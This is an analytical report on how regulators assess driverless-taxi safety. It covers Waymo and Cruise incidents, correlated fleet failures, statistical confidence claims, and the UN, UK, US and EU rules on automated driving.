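On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond properly to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency planned to meet the developers by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against any that didn't address significant safety concerns.

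The letter calls this a "functional insufficiency" and says that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". Developers therefore can't blame these failures on the impossibility of listing every situation in advance, since they know their vehicles will meet fire engines. The letter shows that the regulator considers the problem widespread, but it names no company, gives no dates or counts, and doesn't say whether anybody has fixed the problem.

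The press has reported several other cases. The details below come from *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article from the news aggregator HeadTopics. Its account of the January bus incident conflicts with the NTSB's, so these details are much less certain than those in the recall report.

| Case | First reported | Response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Power cut in San Francisco** | December 2025: taxis stalled at dark traffic lights | Waymo suspended service, and people had to retrieve at least 63 taxis | HeadTopics describes no lasting repair |
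| **Closed construction zones** | Early April 2026, in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving | Taxis entered active construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, and Waymo expanded a recall to over 3,000 vehicles |
| **Flooded road in San Antonio** | Late April 2026: an empty taxi slowed but did not stop | Waymo removed roads at high risk of flooding from its service areas | Engineers were still working on a technical fix |

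In San Antonio, the taxi's software had detected that the water might be too deep, so better detection alone would not have kept the taxi out of the water. Someone had to decide how a taxi should act when it is unsure how deep the water is. Removing roads from the ODD is quick and probably effective for roads known to flood, but water can also collect where it never has before.

The construction cases suggest that narrow repairs may leave the underlying problem unfixed. A restriction on freeways addresses the place where engineers first saw the problem, but if the underlying weakness is misreading closures, it will appear again wherever taxis can still encounter one. HeadTopics reports at least 13 entries into closed zones within five weeks.

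These events can all happen without affecting the crash averages. A taxi that delays an ambulance may contribute to a death without touching anybody. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the taxi, even if the taxi may have contributed, because the human data leave out such vehicles too. That keeps the comparison fair, but an assessor interested in all the harm a fleet causes would have to count these cases separately. Waymo relies on its safety case, not the averages, to decide whether its taxis are safe enough.

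### When one weakness affects every taxi

A human driver who doesn't understand the rules about school buses endangers children on a few routes. Waymo's August release put the same fault into as many as 3,067 vehicles. The company could repair them all within two weeks, which would be impossible with 3,067 human drivers. But if a repair misses part of the problem, every vehicle keeps the same weakness.

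Releasing software gradually gives limited protection against rare faults. About four weeks passed between the August release and its broad deployment, and the first known event came about a week after most of the fleet had the software. If a fleet of 3,000 encounters a fault once a week, a trial group of 100 would take about seven months to encounter it. The trial would usually miss such a fault, though it would reveal one that appears every day.

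The power cut shows how a response that is safe for one taxi can be dangerous for a fleet. A taxi that stops at a dark traffic light and requests help is behaving cautiously. When dozens do so at once, they block the streets, and in San Francisco they reportedly held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Remote assistance can also become overloaded. If 200 taxis request help at once and 20 operators each need a minute per request, the last requests take ten minutes to resolve. A safety case based on normal answering times would underestimate these delays when timely help mattered most.

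Correlated failures have little effect on the figures for ordinary crashes. If the taxis' 182 injury crashes had come in groups of four, chance would move the count by about 27 in either direction instead of 13, which is still small beside a reduction of more than 800. The variety of conditions in the miles matters more. Waymo's 271 million miles include a great many ordinary junctions but very few city-wide power cuts, and the sample size for power cuts is the number of power cuts, not the number of miles. Even if the fleet handled ten of them without failing, we could conclude only that it fails in fewer than about 26% of power cuts, at 95% confidence.

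A company would learn more about this kind of event by analysing what its taxis share, such as a map, a mobile network, a remote assistance centre or a rule about dark traffic lights. It could then simulate the loss of each one across the whole fleet instead of testing one taxi at a time.

### What other companies disclose

Most other operators do not publish enough data for anyone to repeat these comparisons. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but no national rule requires them to report mileage. Teoh and colleagues found that companies other than Waymo release little or no mileage data.

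A crash count doesn't show how safe a company's cars are unless we also know how many miles they drove. The IIHS study includes ten crashes involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, that a reasonable person might have reported. If Zoox's cars had driven 2 million miles during the study period, their rate would have been 5 crashes per million miles, higher than that of human drivers, but if they had driven 10 million, it would have been 1 per million, lower than Waymo's.

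Comparing the mix of crashes doesn't solve this. About 35% of the crashes reported for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, were serious enough that somebody might have called the police, compared with 18% for Waymo. Cruise's cars may have crashed more severely, or they may have had fewer minor bumps. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and NHTSA later imposed a consent order because the company had failed to report that crash fully, so even compulsory reports need checking. NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor damage in June 2025, so a fall in reported crashes since then may reflect the new rule.

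Tesla publishes safety figures for FSD, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office notes that, by Tesla's own account, poor mobile coverage or damaged communication equipment may prevent the company from recording some events. The office argues that the worst crashes may therefore be missing. If the connection failed in half of all serious crashes, the published rate of serious crashes would be half the true rate. Even complete figures for FSD would reveal little about Tesla's robotaxis, because a supervising driver prevents some of the crashes that the software would otherwise cause.

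Waymo's record can't replace the missing data on these other fleets. Some of them may be as safe as Waymo's, and a lack of data doesn't show that a company's cars are dangerous. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo's taxis in new places. A city considering a different operator would have to rely on that company's tests and safety case until its cars had driven enough reported miles.

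## Putting confidence claims to regulators and assessors

An assessor judging a robotaxi company works mostly from data and documents the company supplies. The assessor needs to know which system a safety claim covers, repeat the calculation behind it, trace its figures back to records, and recognise later events that would prove it wrong. How the company states the claim can make this much easier or almost impossible.

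### A claim that an assessor can check

Suppose a company has run one software release for six weeks. Its taxis have driven 12 million miles and had six crashes that injured somebody. The company wants to keep the release in service for another 12 weeks and puts this claim to the assessor:

| Part of the claim | What the company states |
|---|---|
| **Property and limit** | Fewer than one injury crash per million miles, whoever is at fault |
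| **ODD** | Mapped streets in one city, up to 45 miles per hour, no snow, no roads known to flood |
| **System** | Release 14, with the present sensors, maps and remote assistance centre |
| **Period** | The next 12 weeks, or until the next release if that comes sooner |
| **Evidence** | Six injury crashes in 12 million miles on this release, plus the tests before release and the safety case |
| **Assumptions** | The company knows of every injury crash, and the mix of trips and weather will stay similar |
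| **Confidence** | 90% |
| **Strongest remaining doubts** | The six weeks included little heavy rain and no city-wide power cut, and 12 million miles show almost nothing about deaths |
| **Grounds for withdrawal** | Ten injury crashes within four weeks; any taxi driving past a stopped school bus; an injury crash missing from the company's records; more than 5% of calls to remote operators waiting over ten seconds |

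If an assessor starts by treating all rates as equally plausible, the driving record alone supports about 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit of one injury crash per million miles. If the rate were exactly at the limit, the company would expect 12 crashes and would have six or fewer only 4.6% of the time. The company then allows a 5% chance that one of its assumptions is false, which reduces its confidence to about 0.95 × 0.95, or 90%. An assessor who thinks 5% is too low can see where it enters the calculation and try another figure.

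The assumption about unknown crashes needs the closest attention. If the company had missed one crash, the true count would be seven, and a fleet whose crash rate was exactly at the limit would have seven or fewer crashes 9% of the time.

The company chose ten crashes in four weeks because a fleet with a true rate of 0.5 per million miles would reach that count less than 1% of the time, while a fleet at twice the limit would reach it about 96% of the time. A fleet just over the limit would usually stay below ten, so the assessor might ask for a second count over a longer period. The grounds about school buses and remote operators can be met without anyone being hurt.

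A claim that the taxis are "ten times safer than humans" would be much harder to check. It doesn't specify the crashes, the roads, the human drivers or the software release, and it gives no probability. The multiple depends on which crashes are counted. In Waymo's published figures, its taxis are about twice as safe as human drivers for front-to-rear injury crashes and more than ten times as safe for serious injuries. The claim also has no end date, so a company could keep repeating it after a bad release, because the average over all its past driving would hardly change for months.

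### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules on automated driving, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, they apply the same technical requirements through two legal systems. A manufacturer has to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent human driver within its operational design domain (ODD).

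The manufacturer needs a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities it uses to find and control risks. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, this system must cover development, production, deployment and later monitoring, and authorities can audit it. At a taxi company, an auditor might ask who has the authority to stop a release, or how a school district's complaint reaches engineers who can act on it.

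The manufacturer must also submit a safety case showing that the system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity" because it connects the hazards, the tests and the later monitoring. Authorities would judge whether the evidence is suitable and could ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

The tests must include simulation, track driving and driving on real roads, according to *ADS* (2026), a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* adds that test environments must meet strict credibility criteria, so a company that tests its taxis in simulated fog would have to show how closely the simulation matches real fog.

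Assessors can run their own confirmatory tests. Under guidance proposed in April 2026 and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, they may choose scenarios based on the system's design and the claims in its safety case. The scenarios can lie inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. An assessor of the model claim might start light snow during a simulated trip to check whether the taxi detects that it has left its ODD. If the system collides with something during testing, the manufacturer must find the root cause. If the system contributed to the collision, the manufacturer must also show before approval how it has dealt with the causes.

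Each vehicle must carry a data storage system that records safety-relevant information, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report critical and significant occurrences. The guidance includes templates for short-term and periodic reports, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, a status paper on the monitoring rules.

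Some of the reporting thresholds depend on what triggers a vehicle's crash recorder. Two industry associations have warned that this works badly for heavy vehicles, because triggers such as sudden braking are unreliable signs of a crash. A crash recorder also wouldn't respond to a taxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. The authority would learn of this only if another reporting category covered it.

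The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, ties reporting deadlines to severity. As adopted in 2022, it required manufacturers to notify authorities of critical occurrences without delay and to report, within one month, certain other problems that needed a remedy. Manufacturers also had to file a yearly report showing whether performance on the road was consistent with what the authority had assessed before approval. An assessor can use this report to check the original confidence claim, which a list of crashes alone wouldn't allow.

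### Why the rules rely on judgment

Japan's representative told the World Forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service reporting than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026).

Fixed tests work better for brakes than for learned driving systems. A brake that stops a car on one dry track will stop it on another, but a learned system can behave differently when a pedestrian wears a different coat. If an authority sets 20 fixed scenarios, a car that fails in 5% of scenarios overall has a 36% chance of passing them all, and the developer could tune the car to those 20 without improving it elsewhere. Detailed tests can also favour the designs that existed when officials wrote them. In its comments on the draft, the American Association of Motor Vehicle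 Administrators supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

Two competent authorities could read the same safety case and reach different conclusions. This is a particular problem under type approval, the system that Regulation No. 185 serves. An authority in one country examines the vehicle before anyone may sell it, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept that authority's approval.

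Regulation No. 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In a treaty notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force within about a month of the vote.

According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), countries that belong to the relevant agreement are expected to start the process of bringing some or all of the regulation into national law. If a country decides that it can't, it writes to the World Forum to explain why. A country that adopts the rules can enforce them through type approval, in which officials read the safety case before the first sale. It can instead use self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that its own vehicle complies and officials might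 read the safety case only after something has gone wrong.

Countries can also add to the text. China told the working party that its national rules would build on the draft with more detailed provisions. China's mandatory standard, published on 30 July 2026, applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### What the guidance leaves open

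According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party responsible for automated vehicles submitted a guidance document dated 13 November 2026 to the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November. The document is meant to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently, but the drafts create no new obligations and leave several of the hardest judgments to the people who write or read the safety case.

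A proposal from the spring of 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would have the manufacturer explain how it determines the safety level of a "competent and careful" human driver, allowing for national differences. Two companies could therefore choose different benchmarks. The choice of benchmark alone can change the estimated reduction in Waymo's injury crashes from 82% to 57%. An assessor would therefore need to examine the benchmark as closely as Waymo's crash record.

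The proposed guidance on coverage is similarly open and sets no numerical target. Manufacturers can describe how much they have tested in terms of operating environments, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, but according to a footnote, none of these is enough by itself. For tests of how a system falls back to a safe state, the revised explanation of "sufficient" no longer mentions user numbers or statistical methods for choosing a sample size. Another passage, however, encourages manufacturers to justify the number of participants in their tests and warns them not to test only on engineers.

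The rules also contain little so far on remote help. A British paper of October 2026 distinguishes remote driving, in which a person takes over the driving task, from remote assistance, in which the person only gives information while the system keeps driving. It suggests that drafters might later propose requirements for what a system does when the expected help doesn't arrive. That behaviour was one of the things that mattered most during San Francisco's power cut.

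In an end-to-end system, a single learned model turns sensor readings into driving decisions. Japan has pointed out that engineers have trouble reproducing such a system's behaviour or finding the root cause of an accident, yet the guidance calls for a root cause analysis after every collision in testing. If a company can say only that retraining stopped the collision from happening again, the assessor has to decide whether that counts as an explanation. Japan proposes to identify the issues before considering changes to the rules.

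According to GlobalAutoRegs, British officials have also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 with no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore meet every assessment provision while some requirements go unexamined. The definition of "other road user" is unsettled too. One group proposed including animals, and some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

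GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group expects at least two rounds of amendments in its next phase. One Dutch proposal would have manufacturers run an "AI management system" covering data, training, testing and monitoring, so that authorities would not have to reapprove every updated model. This resembles the change control plans that American regulators accept for medical software. The proposal would save a great deal of work but make the assessor even more dependent on the company's own procedures.

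### Britain, the United States and other regimes

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles and use them in deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. The draft principles of June 2026 keep the careful and competent standard.

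Matching careful and competent drivers is harder than matching the human average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Suppose careful and competent drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as drivers in general. A fleet with 40% fewer such crashes per mile than the average would be safer than current traffic but still fail the standard. Without mileage figures for careful drivers, an assessor would have to estimate their crash rate from a model or from the share of crashes that involve obvious misconduct.

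The Act also requires a company to take legal responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives. A company that gives the authorities false safety information, or withholds relevant information, can be guilty of a crime, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their vehicles to federal standards that cover equipment such as brakes and lights. None of these standards sets a level of driving skill for software. The federal regulator, NHTSA, has examined how 81 of them apply to unconventional vehicles (*Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment*, 2025). Manufacturers can use that work to learn how to certify a car without a steering wheel, for example, but not to determine whether the car drives well.

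NHTSA is also updating its guidance on automated driving. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the new version may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, emergency responders and road works. Because the guidance is voluntary, a company could ignore it and still sell its cars.

Crash reporting is compulsory. The June 2025 amendment to NHTSA's order gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one. NHTSA has since asked for permission to collect the reports for three more years, with fewer requirements and a greater focus on safety-critical information. The agency can therefore learn of a serious crash within a week, but it may never have seen the safety argument that the crash contradicts.

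The EU's AI Act has a comparable reporting system for high-risk AI outside vehicle law, such as learned software that helps a city manage its traffic. The provider must follow a monitoring plan after the system goes on sale and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. These duties are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment that month had moved their start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as traffic management and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

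A military system usually has no outside regulator. The department that buys it also tests it and decides whether to use it. Kapusta and colleagues propose a claims-based framework for the US Department of Defense, meant to work for every kind of purchasing programme and to let the department field AI faster without overlooking serious risks. Programme staff would state claims about the mission and its risks, and gather evidence for each. A commander could then question specific claims, for example by asking whether a drone's object detector that was tested over farmland still works in a desert. But the department has a stake both in fielding systems quickly and in what the assessment concludes, and secrecy limits who else can check the claims.

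### What Cruise left out

In October 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, lost its standing with regulators because of a single incomplete account of a crash. On 2 October a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, but its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and began to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

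Cruise employees showed regulators a video of the crash the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, later found that the employees had relied on the video to reveal the dragging instead of describing it, and that a poor internet connection may have interrupted the video. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October and accused it of misrepresenting safety information. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA, and another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

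Cruise reported the crash, so omitting the dragging would not have changed its crash count. But the omission left regulators without the part of the incident that counted most against the safety case. A human driver largely caused the first impact, whereas Cruise's software alone caused the dragging.

One such discovery weakens everything else a company has reported. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 5% chance that a company's reporting is unreliable. Suppose also that an unreliable company leaves something important out of its account of a serious crash half the time, and a reliable one does so 1% of the time, by mistake. After finding one such omission, the assessor should put the probability that the company is unreliable at about 72%. If this were the company with six injury crashes in 12 million miles, its record would support only about 26% confidence instead of 90%. Its taxis might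 be as safe as before, but the assessor could no longer tell from the company's data.

### Why assessors struggle

Most assessors cannot practically collect the data themselves. They can audit the company's records, but random checks rarely find a single missing crash. Suppose a company has logged 3,000 minor contacts as harmless, but one of them injured a cyclist. That crash would be enough to push confidence in the model claim below the stated level, but an assessor who re-examines 300 of the logs at random has a 10% chance of picking it. Comparing the company's list with police, hospital and insurance records is more likely to reveal the crash, although privacy law may make those records hard to obtain.

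People who understand these systems well are also scarce, and developers can usually pay them more than a public authority can. In the negotiations on the UN rules, Switzerland asked whether the provision on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to countries that receive an approval granted elsewhere. The United Kingdom answered that it would apply only to the authority granting the approval. Small countries therefore don't each have to hire a team of experts, but cars approved after a weak assessment in one country can be driven in many others.

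Regulators sometimes respond to the shortage by delegating work. American aviation authorities let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on the government's behalf, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. British officials have suggested letting suppliers of automated driving systems obtain approval separately from the vehicle manufacturers who install them. Independent auditors could then examine a system once instead of repeating the work for every vehicle. The officials also warn that a supplier might withhold information from the manufacturer, and that it might be unclear which company was legally responsible after a crash.

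Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some evidence confidential, such as protecting trade secrets and passengers' privacy, but the gaps affect what outsiders can conclude. The insurance institute's researchers, for instance, had to classify crashes from descriptions that companies had partly redacted. A company could reduce the problem by letting the assessor inspect all the evidence on site while publishing only the claim, the crash and mileage figures, and the assessor's reasons.

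A safety case can also mislead without containing a false statement, because the people who write it want it approved. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who produced it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards unresolved and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. The review also criticised QinetiQ, the independent adviser, for not examining the work closely enough.

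### Remedies, and the case for fixed tests

A counter-case can help correct a one-sided argument, but it also matters who picks the assessor. If the company does, it may prefer one who asks fewer questions. A regulator could instead assign the assessor and charge the company a standard fee. The proposed UN guidance mentions ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for the competence and impartiality of laboratories, but manufacturers and outside testers do not have to be accredited under it.

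Authorities can also learn from one another through the UN working party's task force on exchanging information about scenarios. A country that discovers how driverless taxis fail at flooded roads could pass the scenario on before the same cars arrive elsewhere. The European Commission is studying which safety performance indicators regulators could use. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, judged by following distance, a randomly chosen crash looked riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. But the dataset came from human drivers, so following distance may work less well as a measure for driverless taxis.

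All of these remedies still require trust in somebody's judgment, which is why fixed performance tests remain attractive. They give every manufacturer the same task, anyone with a test track can repeat them, and a well-written document can't compensate for a failure. They can also define "competent". UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule for automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of a competent driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and 0.75 seconds more to start braking, and then brakes at 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. If another car cuts in and the gap is closing at 40 kilometres per hour, this driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision, ignoring the time the brakes take to reach full force. An automated car that hits the other vehicle after the same cut-in at 30 metres has done worse than the model driver.

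Manufacturers can design for a known test, however. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A developer of learned software might produce a similar result unintentionally by training it on scenarios that resemble the test. Assessors can make this harder by keeping the exact speeds, clothing and positions secret and changing them for each test.

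Fixed tests are therefore most useful for rejecting bad systems. A taxi that can't stop for a pedestrian on a dry track should not carry passengers, however good its safety case. But passing that test is little evidence that the taxi can handle flooded roads or failed traffic lights, so the assessor still has to read the argument for those conditions and check the records behind it. The UN rules allow for both kinds of check through confirmatory testing. However, they don't require an authority to run any particular number of these tests, so a manufacturer could face a demanding examination in one country and a brief demonstration in another, and the two approvals would be equally valid.
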